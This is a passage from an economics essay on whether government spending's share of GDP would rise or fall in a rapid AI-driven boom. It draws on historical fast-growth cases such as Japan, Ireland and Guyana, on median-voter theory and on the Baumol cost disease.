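The trouble appears well before the share gets near such a ceiling. With an elasticity of 1.2 and a starting share of 40%, the equation gives a final share of 42% if income rises tenfold at 2% a year, but 61% if it rises tenfold at 30% a year. People end up equally rich in both cases. The final shares differ because the brake acts each year, and a tenfold rise takes 116 years at 2% growth but only nine at 30%.

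Bastianin and colleagues do not apply their equation to explosive growth, and their own reasoning gives little support for this result. They say that a government should stop expanding when the benefit of a larger share equals its cost. Neither side of that comparison depends on how fast the economy is growing. The natural repair is to let both the accelerator and the brake work per unit of growth:

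$$\frac{ds}{d\ln Y}=(e-1)\,s-\kappa\,s^2.$$

The ceiling is then $(e-1)/\kappa$ however fast the economy grows. With the same numbers, it stays at 46%, and the share reaches 42% once the economy has grown tenfold, whether that takes nine years or a century.

The historical record also fits the repaired version better. Japan's growth slowed sharply after 1990, which should have lowered the ceiling on its spending share, but the share rose from 31.3% to 35.9% over the next six years. Gallegati and Tamberi find three long swings in the growth of the share across 17 countries, with peaks in the 1910s, the late 1930s and the early 1970s. GDP growth had only one large peak, in the early 1960s, so faster growth can't explain the first two swings.

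They also find that these swings came mostly from changes in how fast governments raised spending, while GDP growth was comparatively steady. In an AI boom, GDP would instead be moving fast, which has almost no precedent in the long record.

A curve of the state's share against income would suit the tenfold economy better, and Gallegati and Tamberi estimate one without assuming its shape. The share rises slowly at low incomes, steeply at middle incomes and more gently at high incomes, though with less smoothing of the data the curve turns upwards again at the top. When they follow countries separately, the share tends to fall at the highest incomes. The tenfold economy lies far beyond this income range, and even at the top of the range it is uncertain whether the share rises or falls.

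### Wars, crises and tolerable taxes

Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *Determinants of Government Expenditure*, explain why a war could permanently raise the peacetime limit on taxes. People can want more public spending but refuse to pay for it until an upheaval makes them accept taxes that "in quieter times they would have thought intolerable". By the time it ends, they are used to paying, and the government spends the money on things it had already wanted to do. Peacock and Wiseman call this the displacement effect.

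The First World War fits this explanation well. Between 1913 and 1920 the share rose by 10 to 14 percentage points in France, Germany and Britain, but by only half a point in neutral Sweden. Tanzi and Schuknecht note that governments kept taxes high after the war and spent the revenue mostly on civilian purposes. Steuerle observes that the US Congress raised federal taxes mainly during the two world wars. *The Displacement Hypothesis and Government Spending in the United Kingdom* finds four lasting shifts in British data going back to 1836.

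Displacement fits the growth after 1960 badly. Sweden's share almost doubled in twenty years of peace and overtook the share of every country in the table that had fought. Gallegati and Tamberi accept displacement as an explanation for the swings before the Second World War but not for the swing after it. Leaving out the war years barely changes the curve that Bastianin and colleagues fit to the G7. The ceiling moves by about a percentage point, and the year of fastest growth moves from 1955 to 1958.

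Not every crisis leaves a larger state behind. American government spending reached 45% of GDP in 2020, during the pandemic, then fell to about 36%. Governments borrowed much of the money, so taxpayers did not get used to a higher tax burden. Peacock and Wiseman could therefore fairly say that the pandemic did not trigger their mechanism.

Their theory implies a roughly constant share during a calm AI boom. Steuerle notes that the ratio of taxes to GDP has been fairly steady in rich countries since about 2000, and voters might keep tolerating that ratio. Sudden mass unemployment might be a large enough upheaval to raise the share permanently. But wartime governments raised tax rates because they urgently needed money, and a government whose revenue was already doubling every three years might be able to support the unemployed without raising rates.

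### When average income pulls away from the median

Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, leave out public services and ask how much redistribution voters will choose. In their model, the government taxes everyone's income at the same rate and divides the proceeds equally. People with below-average incomes gain from higher taxes until those taxes discourage too much work. If everyone can vote and the majority decides, the outcome depends on the voter with the median income.

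A simplified version shows what matters. Let $m$ be the median voter's income before tax, $\bar y$ the average income, and $\tau$ the tax rate. If the waste from taxation is $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\tau^2\bar y$ per person, the median voter ends up with

$$(1-\tau)m+\tau\bar y-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\tau^2\bar y,$$

and the rate that suits her best is

$$\tau^{*}=\frac{1-m/\bar y}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, a voter on 80% of average income wants a tax rate of 20%, and a voter on 40% wants a rate of 60%. The formula does not include the level of income, so the rate would not change if AI made everyone ten times richer. But if most of the new income went to a few owners, average income would rise relative to the median, and voters would want far larger transfers.

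Of all the explanations here, this one gives the strongest reason to expect the share to rise in an AI boom, but the evidence for it is poor. Meltzer and Richard found support for it in a 1983 follow-up, but *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* finds little in data on American states from 1979 to 1991. Luo (2021) concludes that the evidence has generally gone against the prediction. Lindert notes that social spending tends to be lower in countries where pre-tax incomes are more unequal, the opposite of what the model implies. Trends over time also fit the model poorly, since inequality fell in most rich countries in the mid-twentieth century, while the state was growing fastest, and rose in the United States after 1980, when the share levelled off.

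Some of these tests are weaker than they look. An American state that taxes its rich heavily may lose them to a neighbouring state, whatever its median voter wants. Median income has also not yet fallen to, say, a fifth of the average in any rich democracy, but it might if the labour share fell towards zero and few people owned much capital. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, suggest that the source of the inequality matters too. This is relevant to AI because past tests rely largely on differences in earnings, whereas an AI windfall would go mainly to owners of capital.

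### The spread of the vote and the growing number of pensioners

Lindert puts more weight on who can vote and how old they are. His most striking case is British poor relief, which fell from 2.66% of GDP in 1820 to 0.86% in 1880, although Britain had become far richer. Parliament had cut it sharply in 1834, when most working men could not vote. In *The Rise of Social Spending, 1880–1930* (1994), Lindert finds that democracy, demography and religion did more than income growth to raise transfers in that half-century.

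Comparisons between countries show the same pattern for part of the period. Richer countries had higher social spending in the early nineteenth century and have had it again since 1960, but the link disappeared in between, when Argentina, Australia, Canada and the United States had grown rich but still spent very little. In 2010 the correlation between income per person and the social spending share was 0.77 across 70 countries, so income almost certainly matters. High social spending may require both the money and an electorate that wants to spend it this way.

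Governments have also built welfare states without free elections. Bismarck introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s to draw workers away from revolutionary socialism, as Higgs recounts, and by the 1960s the Soviet Union spent about as much of its GDP on social programmes as Western Europe did. Fear of unrest seems to have taken the place of electoral pressure. In the democracies, most adults could vote well before spending grew fastest, so the extension of the vote does not explain why the rise came when it did.

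Ageing explains less than one might think. Lindert uses the identity

$$\frac{\text{pensions}}{\text{GDP}}=\text{share of people over 65}\times\frac{\text{pension spending per person over 65}}{\text{GDP per person}}.$$

In France the share of people over 65 doubled between 1910 and 2010, from 8.4% to 17%. That alone would have raised pension spending from 0.26% of GDP to about 0.5%. Pension spending actually rose to 13.6% of GDP, because spending per person over 65 rose from 3% of GDP per capita to 80%. Older voters may have helped bring about this increase in generosity, but it was a political choice rather than an automatic result of longer lives.

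Neither of Lindert's main forces, the spread of voting rights and population ageing, would change the state's share of spending much in a rapid AI boom. Nearly every adult citizen can already vote, and the proportion of pensioners changes little in nine years. The generosity of pensions relative to income could change quickly, in either direction. It has fallen since 1987 in Germany and since 1992 in Sweden, although pensions there kept their real value.

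### Employers who keep records

The explanations so far concern how much people want the state to spend. In *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, the economists Henrik Kleven, Claus Thustrup Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez ask how governments became able to collect the money. A farmer who sells vegetables for cash can hide much of his income. A large company can't easily do so, because it needs accurate accounts to run its business and many of its employees know what it pays. The company and its staff could save tax by agreeing to report lower wages, but any one of them might reveal the agreement.

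The fraud is harder to hide in a firm with more employees. If each employee has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others, a firm with five employees keeps the secret 95% of the time, and one with 500 does so less than 1% of the time. As workers moved from farms and workshops into large firms, governments could therefore tax wages heavily without auditing many people. Higgs makes a similar point about the shift from unrecorded farm income to money payments that appear in business accounts.

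This helps explain why no nineteenth-century government could have run a modern welfare state, however much its voters wanted one, but not how much of the available revenue a country decides to take. Sweden and the United States both had many large employers in 1996, yet government spending was 64% of GDP in Sweden and 32% in the United States.

An AI boom could weaken this source of tax capacity. A company that earned billions with a dozen employees would have few people who could expose a false return, and much less of its income would pass through a payroll. Tax authorities would have to rely far more on the records left by its dealings with banks, customers and suppliers.

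## What happened to the state's share in economies that grew very fast

Most of the long-run figures come from economies growing at 2% or 3% a year, which gives governments time to adjust their budgets as income rises. A few countries have grown much faster, and their public accounts are the nearest thing to evidence about an AI boom. Nineteenth-century Britain grew slowly by modern standards, but it is also relevant because its output rose almost ninefold and its income per head fourfold between 1814 and 1900, while the state's share fell.

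| | Growth of real output, per year | Early share | Share during the boom | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, % of GNP | 2.6% (1814–1900) | 29% (1814) | 9% (1890) | 12% (1905) |
| Japan, % of GDP | 10% (1955–70) | 17.5% (1960) | 19% (1970) | 32% (1980) |
| Ireland, % of GDP | 10% (1995–2000) | 41% (1990) | 35.5% (1995–2008 average) | 21% (2025) |
| Ireland, % of national income | n/a | n/a | 40.9% (1995–2008 average) | 39.3% (2025) |
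| Guyana, % of GDP | 47% (2022–24) | 22.8% (2023) | 22.6% (2024) | 23.7% (2025, forecast) |
| Guyana, % of non-oil GDP | 13% (2023–24) | 52.7% (2023) | 64.9% (2024) | 63.4% (2025, forecast) |

Gross national product (GNP) is GDP plus what residents earn abroad minus what foreigners earn in the country. The Guyanese figures cover only central government.

### Britain after the war with Napoleon

The British figures come from Peacock and Wiseman's *The Growth in Government Expenditure and National Income* (1961). The state's share was about 11% before the war and had returned to that level by 1841.

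Most of the fall in the state's share came from lower interest payments on government debt. In 1822 the government paid £32 million in interest, which was nearly 9% of GNP and almost half of everything it spent. By 1890 interest was about 2% of GNP, which accounts for roughly seven of the ten percentage points by which the state's share fell between those years. Spending on everything except debt and defence rose from 3% of GNP in 1841 to 5% in 1890.

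The government did not need to repay much of the debt for this to happen. It owed close to 180% of GDP in 1815 and 29% on the eve of the First World War, according to *300 years of UK public finance data* from the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster. Had the debt stayed the same in pounds, the growth of money income would have cut it to about 42% of GDP by 1900. Falling prices slowed the process, because output rose almost ninefold in real terms over the period but only about fourfold in money terms.

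Old debts would also shrink relative to GDP in the tenfold economy. But if AI made most goods much cheaper, money GDP could grow far less than real GDP, and debts fixed in dollars would shrink by less than the tenfold figure suggests. Most of Britain's debt also had no repayment date, whereas a modern treasury has to refinance much of its debt within a few years, probably at far higher interest rates if the economy were growing at 30%.

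British politicians also wanted a small state. *From Fiscal-Military State to Laissez-Faire State, 1760-1850* argues that the movement for cheap government after 1815 began as a reaction against the state's wartime growth. Chancellors judged their budgets in pounds and paid little attention to the state's share of the economy. In 1870 the Liberal politician John Bright proposed limiting spending to £70 million. Parliament never adopted the limit, but it would have lowered the state's share whenever the economy grew.

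Scholars disagree about why Britain gave up small government. Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *Government Expenditure by Economic and Functional Categories*, stress the wider franchise of 1884 and a new belief that public spending could create income. The economic historian Walker Hanlon thinks opinion followed events. In *What can we learn from Britain’s laissez-faire experiment?*, he describes ministers who praised small government while passing laws to deal with sewage, epidemics, factory smoke and illiteracy. The dates fit his account of how the change began, since Parliament acted on factory pollution in 1863 and on schooling in 1870, but they give it less support on the size of the state, because the state's share was still only 9% in 1890.

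AI could create problems of the kind Hanlon describes. Whether solving them would raise the state's share of spending depends on the remedy, because a school system costs far more than a factory inspectorate.

### Japan's boom and the welfare state that followed

Japan is a better test of how very fast growth affects the state's share. Its economy grew by an average of about 10% a year between 1955 and 1970, based on the yearly rates in the Ministry of Finance's *1965-1971 Fiscal and Monetary Policies for the Internationalist, Welfare State*, and real income per head almost quadrupled. Yet the central government's main budget stayed roughly constant as a share of national income throughout.

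Japan's government used tax cuts to return much of the extra revenue from growth. *Japanese Economic Success* describes officials who kept welfare and defence spending low, balanced the budget and still cut taxes every year. National and local taxes, excluding social security, fell from 22.4% of national income in 1951 to 18.9% in 1970, according to Econlib, an online economics library.

Even so, spending commitments were building up. In January 1968 the finance minister, Mikio Mizuta, warned that the budget was becoming rigid. Public wages, medical care, debt service and other mandatory items alone were pushing it up by about 10% a year. This did not raise the state's share while GDP in money terms was growing by about 17% a year, but it would have been a serious problem in a slower economy.

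Growth slowed just after the government made its largest commitments. In 1973 it made health care free for older people, raised pensions and linked them to consumer prices. The boom ended that year, and by 1980 the state's share had risen from 19% to 32%.

Most of this could have been a budget catching up, at an ordinary pace, with what people had wanted all along. Suppose voters had wanted a share of 32% from the start, and the government closed 22% of the gap each year, the speed that Lamartina and Zaghini estimate for rich countries. With growth of 10% a year, the share would have stayed between 20% and 23%, depending on how soon each budget reacted to new income. The actual share was 19%, just below that range.

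I doubt that it does, though. Nothing suggests that Japanese voters in 1960 already wanted the state they would have in 1980. The government cut taxes every year, so it wasn't struggling to spend its revenue, and the finance ministry describes catching up with other countries' welfare benefits as a major aim of the later 1960s. So people probably came to want a higher level of spending during the boom, partly because they could see what welfare states provided in richer countries.

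Low spending may also have helped Japan grow. The Joint Economic Committee's *The Size and Functions of Government and Economic Growth* (1998), written for the US Congress, reports that spending averaged 20.1% of GDP in the five fastest-growing economies of 1980–95, less than half the average for rich countries. It cites this as evidence that small governments promote growth. But the comparison can't separate that explanation from others, because fast growth also holds the share down, and poor countries with young populations tend to have both small states and room to catch up.

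### Ireland's two denominators

Irish GDP grew by about 10% a year between 1995 and 2000. The state's share had already fallen from 51% in 1980 to 41% in 1990, before the boom, and it kept falling. McLaughlin, in *State spending has lagged GDP growth*, thought most changes in the share were probably unplanned, because outcomes differed so widely from the government's projections.

Spending then grew faster. Moore reports that it rose 46% in real terms between 2000 and 2007, which growing tax receipts made possible under the EU's deficit rules. In the crash that followed, unemployment went from 4.7% in mid-2007 to almost 14% three years later, according to TASC (2010), a Dublin think tank, and the government had to make cuts. Over a longer period, *Boston or Berlin Appendices* (2025) finds that Irish public investment also tends to rise in booms, when builders are busiest, and fall in downturns.

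More recent Irish figures have a different problem, because they include a lot of output that has little to do with anyone living in Ireland. Foreign multinationals have moved patents to Ireland and book the profits there, and aircraft leasing companies register their fleets there. Hennessy, Lawless and O'Connor, in *Productivity growth in Europe*, note that labour productivity in the sectors that foreign firms dominate is six times that in domestic ones.

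The statistical office therefore publishes modified gross national income (GNI*). To calculate it, the office subtracts from GDP the income that goes to owners abroad and adds what residents earn abroad. It then subtracts the profits of companies that have moved little more than their headquarters to Ireland, and the depreciation of foreign-owned patents and leased aircraft. The European Commission considers GNI* a more accurate guide to residents' incomes than GDP.

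Ireland's GNI* was €340 billion in 2025, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report June 2026* (2026), compared with a GDP of about €638 billion. Government spending was 21% of GDP but 39.3% of GNI*. Spending grew by 6.4% in 2025, far less than GDP but slightly more than GNI*, which grew by 5.9%, so spending fell as a share of GDP but rose slightly as a share of GNI*.

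Ireland still spends less than most of Western Europe when its spending is measured as a share of GNI*. Conroy (2025), in *Boston or Berlin?*, attributes this largely to a young population, which needs less spending on pensions and health care. That advantage will fade as the population ages, and the Fiscal Council expects spending to reach 41.3% of GNI* by 2030.

The Irish state does collect some tax on the multinationals' income. Corporation tax raised €32.9 billion in 2025, 17.2% more than the year before, according to the CSO's *Revenue and Expenditure*. That was more than a fifth of all government revenue. But even if all the corporation tax had come from the roughly €300 billion of output that GNI* leaves out, the state would have collected only about a tenth of that output, while its other revenue came to a third of GNI*.

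Corporation tax revenue is also risky, because a handful of companies pay most of it. The Fiscal Council calculates that without the part officials consider a windfall, the 2025 budget surplus of 3.3% of GNI* would be a deficit of 2.1%. The government plans to spend five of every six euros of corporation tax on continuing commitments.

### Oil money in Guyana, Norway and Saudi Arabia

Guyana is the only case here with growth above 30% a year. Oil production began at the end of 2019, and by late 2023 the economy had tripled (IMF 2023). Oil revenue reached the budget only in 2022, so for two years GDP grew rapidly while the government had no oil revenue to spend.

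Guyana's government spending rose by about 45% in 2024 and its GDP in money terms by 46%, based on figures in the IMF's *Guyana 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), so spending hardly changed as a share of GDP. Spending on roads and other investment rose by more than half, and the government also sent a one-off payment to every adult. Consumer prices rose by only 2.9% over the year.

This counts against the idea that budgets must fall far behind an explosively growing economy. A government with money and many roads still to build can evidently raise its spending fast enough to keep pace. It can also send people cheques quickly, although training nurses would take much longer.

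Guyana's government spending rose from 52.7% to 64.9% of non-oil GDP in a single year. For Guyanese who work outside the oil industry, the state is very large, although its spending looks small as a share of total GDP. Most of the oil income never reaches the state. Even if all of the government's revenue in 2024, plus everything it added to its oil fund, had come from oil, the total would have been less than a third of the oil sector's output.

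Norway takes far more of its oil income, taxing oil companies' profits at 78%, but it saves most of the proceeds. Since 2001 a rule has limited what governments draw from the national oil fund to its expected real return, first set at 4% a year and now at 3%. When gas prices soared in 2022, GDP jumped, but the rule kept most of the new revenue out of the budget. The spending share therefore fell from almost half of GDP to below 40%, even though the government had not shrunk.

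Saudi Arabia spent much more of its windfall as it came in. After oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74, the kingdom built roads, ports and schools, expanded public employment and sold fuel and electricity cheaply. When prices fell in the 1980s, it could not easily take back what it had promised, and it ran a deficit every year from 1983 to 1999. Japan in 1973 and Ireland before 2008 made a milder form of the same mistake by using boom revenue to fund permanent commitments.

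The contrast means that the state's share of spending can rise for decades in one country and fall in another, even if their windfalls are equally large. Whether an oil fund is a good model for AI income is a separate question.

### How far an AI boom would resemble these booms

Excluding oil, none of these economies grew by close to 30% a year for long. Japan's best year in the boom was 1961, at 15.6%, and Guyana's economy outside the oil sector grew by about 13%. Japan and Ireland were also catching up with richer countries, so they could copy foreign technology and, in Japan's case, foreign welfare systems. Americans in an economy ten times as large would have no richer country as a guide, so it is harder to guess what they would want from the state than it was to guess what Japanese voters would want in 1965.

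A larger difference is that an AI boom might reduce employment. Japan's boom created jobs, and the share of its social security budget going to unemployment measures fell from 12.7% in 1965 to 4.6% in 1974. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council calls record employment the clearest sign of the Irish economy's strength. In both countries, wages brought in tax revenue while the need for benefits fell. If AI replaced workers, tax revenue from wages would fall and more people would need benefits. The state's low share during the Japanese and Irish booms is therefore a poor guide to an AI boom with mass unemployment, in which transfers might rise within months.

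Guyana comes closer to that case, because its new income goes to a few companies and very little of it is paid as wages. So does the multinational part of the Irish economy. Growth of this kind can shrink the state's share without changing anything for the people who live there. If a state taxes and spends 40% of GDP, and new foreign-owned data centres add untaxed output worth nine times the country's present GDP, the share drops to 4%.

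If the state collects a tenth of the new output, about the most Ireland can be collecting from its multinationals, and spends all of it, real spending more than triples. Spending still falls to 13% of GDP, but it rises to 68% of residents' income, counting the new tax revenue as part of that income. In a country that hosts foreign-owned AI companies, spending as a share of GDP would therefore be close to meaningless.

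The United States would differ because many of the shareholders of American AI companies live there. Their income would count in both GDP and national income, so measuring state spending against national income instead of GDP would not exclude it. The government could also try to tax that income twice, first as company profit and again when it reached the shareholders. A fall in the American state's share would then mean that the government had failed to tax the windfall or had decided to leave it in private hands.

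All of these countries could also buy from the rest of the world. Guyana could raise public spending by 45% in a year with little inflation partly because it could get steel, machinery and engineers from economies growing at normal speed. If AI made the whole world grow at 30%, every government would compete at the same time for whatever machines still could not supply. A 45% larger budget might then buy very few extra nurses, because most of the increase would go into nurses' pay.

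## The Baumol effect and the cost of public services

Competition for staff also makes public services more expensive in ordinary times, though more slowly than it might in a worldwide AI boom. Wages rise in industries where workers produce more each year, and schools and hospitals have to match them, even though a teacher still teaches about as many children as before. Economists call the resulting rise in the relative cost of such services the Baumol effect, or cost disease, after the economist William Baumol, who described it in 1967 and expected it to keep pushing up city budgets. If it continued through an AI boom, it could raise the state's share of spending even if people's preferences for public services stayed the same.

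### Two sectors, one wage

Suppose a factory worker makes 10 shirts a day and a teacher gives five lessons. Labour is the only cost, and anyone can do either job. A day's wage is then worth 10 shirts, and a lesson costs two shirts. If better methods let the factory worker make 100 shirts a day, the factory wage rises to 100 shirts, and the school has to pay the same or lose its teachers. A lesson now costs 20 shirts, although the teacher still gives five a day.

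Brøns-Petersen (2023), in *The Baumol effect and the growth of Leviathan*, a working paper from the Danish think tank CEPOS, works out what this does to taxes. Let $L_G$ workers provide public services and $L_C$ workers make private goods, and let $E$ be what each private-sector worker produces, starting at 1. Both sectors pay the wage $E$. Leaving out transfers and borrowing, the tax rate needed to pay for public services is

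$$\tau=\frac{E L_G}{E L_G+E L_C}=\frac{L_G}{L_G+L_C}.$$

So the state's share of GDP equals its share of the workforce. If the country employs the same number of teachers and nurses, the state's share of GDP stays the same however much their pay rises, because everyone else's income rises just as fast.

The share rises only if people want more lessons as they get more shirts. Brøns-Petersen assumes that they want public and private consumption to stay in a fixed proportion $c$, which means $L_G=cEL_C$. Putting this into the tax formula gives

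$$\tau=\frac{cE}{cE+1},$$

which approaches 100% as $E$ grows. Take 18.3% of GDP as the starting share of public services, close to the 18.8% that Britain spent in 2019. Then $c$ is 0.224, and the share reaches 69% once private productivity has risen tenfold and 96% once it has risen a hundredfold. At that point almost everyone would be working in a school, a hospital or a government office.

This rise would stop well before 96%, because beyond a certain rate, higher taxes shrink the tax base so much that revenue falls. In Brøns-Petersen's formula, revenue from a proportional tax peaks at a rate of $1/(1+\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the percentage rise in taxable income when take-home pay per hour rises by 1%. If $\eta$ is 0.5, the peak is 67%, so no government could collect the 69%.

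Productivity grows slowly in some private services as well as public ones. A haircut, for example, takes about as much labour as it ever did. If people also want the supply of haircuts and restaurant meals to grow as fast as the supply of shirts, workers will move into those services too. A state that employs a third of all workers in services with slow productivity growth would then end up employing a third of the whole workforce, rather than all of it.

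### When people settle for fewer services

A fixed proportion is an extreme assumption. If a lesson costs ten times as many shirts, people will probably accept fewer lessons per shirt. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily they do this. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, consider a government that provides what households would choose if they had to pay the full cost. If $s$ is the share of public services in total consumption, $p$ is the change in their relative cost and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of substitution, the new share $s'$ satisfies

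$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times p^{\,1-\varepsilon}.$$

When services become more expensive, their share of spending rises if the price elasticity of demand is below one, because people cut back by proportionally less than the price rises. Their share falls if the elasticity is above one.

For 17 European countries between 1970 and 2018, the most reliable estimates of the elasticity between public and private consumption run from 0.60 to 0.74. The midpoint is 0.67. Other ways of analysing the same data give values from about 0.3 to 3.3, however, so even the direction of the effect is less certain than the narrow range suggests. Starting from 18.3%, the formula gives:

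| Elasticity of substitution | Share if services become ten times dearer | Share if they become ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportion) | 69% | 2.2% |
| 0.60 | 36% | 8.2% |
| 0.67 | 32% | 9.5% |
| 0.74 | 29% | 11% |
| 1 | 18.3% | 18.3% |

These estimates extrapolate from a period in which relative prices moved far less than tenfold. With transfers, investment and interest held at their present share of GDP, the total spending share under the middle estimate would rise by 14 percentage points if services became more expensive and fall by nine if they became cheaper.

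Even in the more expensive case, people get more of everything. In the two-sector economy, the share of the workforce providing lessons and hospital visits rises from 18.3% to 32%. People get 77% more of these services, while the amount of everything else rises more than eightfold.

Real GDP in that case is only about 5.6 times its starting level, because public services have not become more productive. For real GDP to grow tenfold while productivity in public services stays at today's level, workers in the rest of the economy would have to become about 24 times as productive. Public services would then cost 24 times as much relative to other goods, and their share would be 39%.

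### What government accounts show

Colombier (2017), in *Unwanted side effects of Baumol's cost disease on a balanced-budget rule*, looked for the effect in 24 rich countries from 1990 to 2010. The test is whether spending rises faster when wages across the economy outgrow productivity, after adjusting for the size of the service sector. A coefficient of one would mean that the cost disease affects a public service fully, and zero that it has no effect.

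The coefficient is just under 0.1 for government spending as a whole and about 0.03 with a narrower definition of the services concerned. It is highest for health care, at roughly 0.16 in one version, and education and culture also show the effect. Transfers such as pensions do not, which Baumol's theory predicts because sending out money takes little labour. Policing and the courts don't show it either, even though they are as labour-intensive as teaching, and Colombier can't convincingly explain why.

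These results are statistically significant but fragile. When Colombier uses instruments to address the possibility that a large service sector itself slows growth, the effect on education is no longer significant, while effects on policing and social security appear. Baumol's theory gives little reason to expect an effect on social security's cash benefits, so the measure may be picking up something else. Colombier also warns that the instruments are weak.

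The evidence for the Baumol effect is stronger in Austria. *Growth of public consumption in Austria* (Köppl-Turyna, Kucsera and Neck, 2017) studies spending on public services since the 1940s and estimates an income elasticity of 0.85, which is too low for Wagner's law. But public services became much more expensive relative to private goods, and demand for them responded little to price. Rising costs can therefore explain why spending grew even though people did not want to spend a larger share of their income on public services as they got richer.

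*Labour Costs and the Size of Government* (Facchini, Melki and Pickering, 2016) reports that the economist Thomas Borcherding attributed 31% of the growth in the size of US government between 1902 and 1978 to the Baumol effect. By that estimate, the effect was substantial, but most of the growth had other causes.

If public services have become more expensive relative to other goods and services, the state has grown less in real terms than in cash terms. Suppose public services' share of GDP doubles from 10% to 20% over fifty years, while their prices rise one percentage point a year faster than the general price level. The price increase alone would raise the share by about 64%. At the original relative prices, the share would have risen to only about 12%.

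Public services can shrink even when government spending stays stable as a share of GDP. Colombier shows that a government that caps this share has to let labour-intensive services fall behind the rest of the economy, and cites evidence that American states had fewer teachers per pupil as costs rose between 1997 and 2010.

The argument depends on measuring the price of public services, which are not sold. Until recently, as Brøns-Petersen notes, national accounts valued these services at what they cost to provide, which assumes that their productivity never grows. If a hospital treated more patients with the same staff, the statistics showed no improvement, and the estimated price of treatment rose too fast. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* rejects the claim that the slow productivity growth of services is only a result of such errors. Even so, a price index based partly on the assumption of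 no productivity growth is weak evidence of how much public services have grown in real terms.

More fundamentally, Brøns-Petersen argues that the Baumol effect can't explain why governments took on so many new tasks. If a government's costs are rising faster than everyone else's, one would expect it to do less. Services that people consume together, such as defence and administration, cost between 6.6% and 8% of GDP in 13 of 15 rich countries in 2019. Services for individuals, mainly schooling and health care, ranged from 6% of GDP in the United States to 18.6% in Sweden. Americans and Swedes have access to much the same technology, so the difference must come mostly from what they asked the state to provide.

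Brøns-Petersen also suspects that some services improve slowly because governments run them. A public body with no competitors has little to gain from reorganising. If so, AI might halve the work of issuing a permit without reducing the number of people who issue permits. But a Norwegian study he cites found the cost disease in private restaurants too, so public ownership can't be the whole cause.

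### Why dearer services can still be affordable

Andersen and Kreiner (2016) argue in *Baumol's cost disease and the sustainability of the welfare state* that the cost disease does not force politicians to raise taxes to harmful levels, cut services or redistribute less, as they are often told it does. Services become more expensive only because the rest of the economy has become more productive, and the same growth provides the money to pay for them.

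A small example shows how their proof works. People earn 100 in total, pay 40 in tax for public services and spend 60 on private goods. Productivity then rises by 10% in private production and not at all in public services. Wages rise by 10% everywhere, so total earnings rise to 110 and the same public services now cost 44. The government raises taxes to 50, which keeps private consumption at 60 and leaves 6 after paying for those services.

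Andersen and Kreiner design a tax increase that takes the whole of people's pay rise. Each person's take-home pay for a given number of hours stays the same, so nobody has a reason to work more or less than before. The government can use the extra revenue to improve services or cut taxes, which leaves everyone better off.

In the strict version of the example, people consume 60 of private goods and 44 of services, so the share of services in total consumption rises from 40% to 42%. If the government gives back the six, the share returns to 40%, and people have the same public services as before and 10% more private goods. The spending share can therefore rise because the country chooses to spend some of its gains on services, not because it is running out of money.

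I find the argument convincing about what a country can afford, but it doesn't settle what voters will accept. In the strict version, average tax rates rise at every level of earnings, and voters may look at the tax rate rather than at what they have left after tax. The model also assumes that all income comes from work and that everyone's wages rise at the same rate. An AI boom could break both assumptions if some workers lost their jobs while the owners of computing capacity received most of the gains.

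### The work that AI leaves undone

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). As Bastani and colleagues summarise it, sectors that are hard to automate can limit growth across the whole economy if they provide something essential, much like Jones's weak links. As shirts become almost free, people spend most of their income on doctors, and the economy can then grow only as fast as medicine improves.

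The substitution formula shows how strong this brake could be. Let $h$ be the share of today's spending that goes on work AI can't improve at all. In the two-sector economy, even if everything else became free, real income could rise by at most a factor of

$$h^{-1/(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With an elasticity of 0.67, that factor is about eight if half of spending goes on such work, and about 170 if only 18.3% does. The elasticity comes from public and private consumption, so applying it to easy and hard tasks is a guess. But it suggests that the economy can grow tenfold only if AI can improve more than half of what people now buy. Public services alone are too small a part of the economy to prevent that growth.

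A very rich country could therefore still have schools and hospitals that work much as they do today. Bastani and colleagues say public services might automate more slowly because of their mix of tasks, people's preference for human contact, and regulation. They cite Swedish research that found AI has less potential to raise efficiency in the welfare sector than elsewhere, although the gap narrowed between 2013 and 2022.

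Public services could become relatively more expensive even if AI took over tasks equally fast in the public and private sectors. They would still use more labour than private production, so a general rise in wages would raise their costs more. This effect depends on wages rising, and it is tiny for moderate growth. Bastani and colleagues find that it adds less than 0.1 percentage points to EU deficits when AI raises output by 12%.

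Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, explains why they might stop. He imagines an economy in which computers can do any job given enough computing power, and that power keeps growing. Some work is a bottleneck: output can't keep growing unless people or machines do more of it. He suggests this may include energy production, science, national defence and policing. Other work is supplementary, which means the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. His examples include hospitality, the arts and the work of judges.

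In this economy, computers eventually take part in all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves. So many people are available for it that their labor is cheap, and replacing them isn't worth the scarce computing power.

No worker can earn more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job. Total wages do not fall below their pre-AI level, because workers could in principle carry on as they did before. But total wages stop rising with GDP, and the labour share falls towards zero.

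This removes the mechanism Baumol described. In his model, a teacher's pay rises because her school must compete for workers with a factory that has become ten times as productive. In Restrepo's model, employers can buy computing power instead, so they have no reason to pay her more as output grows. Her salary may shrink relative to GDP even if she teaches the same class in the same way.

Restrepo's result assumes that computers can replace the human part of a job at some price. He argues that enough computing power could make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine because it lacked empathy. His argument is persuasive for medical diagnosis but less so for companionship in old age or for juries, where people may want a human being as well as a good result. If people kept spending, say, a tenth of their income on human company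 and judgement, the labour share of income could not fall below a tenth.

### A limit set by the labour share

The pay of public servants is part of all the pay in the economy, which gives a simple accounting limit:

$$\frac{\text{pay of public servants}}{\text{GDP}}=\text{labour share}\times\text{public servants' share of all pay}.$$

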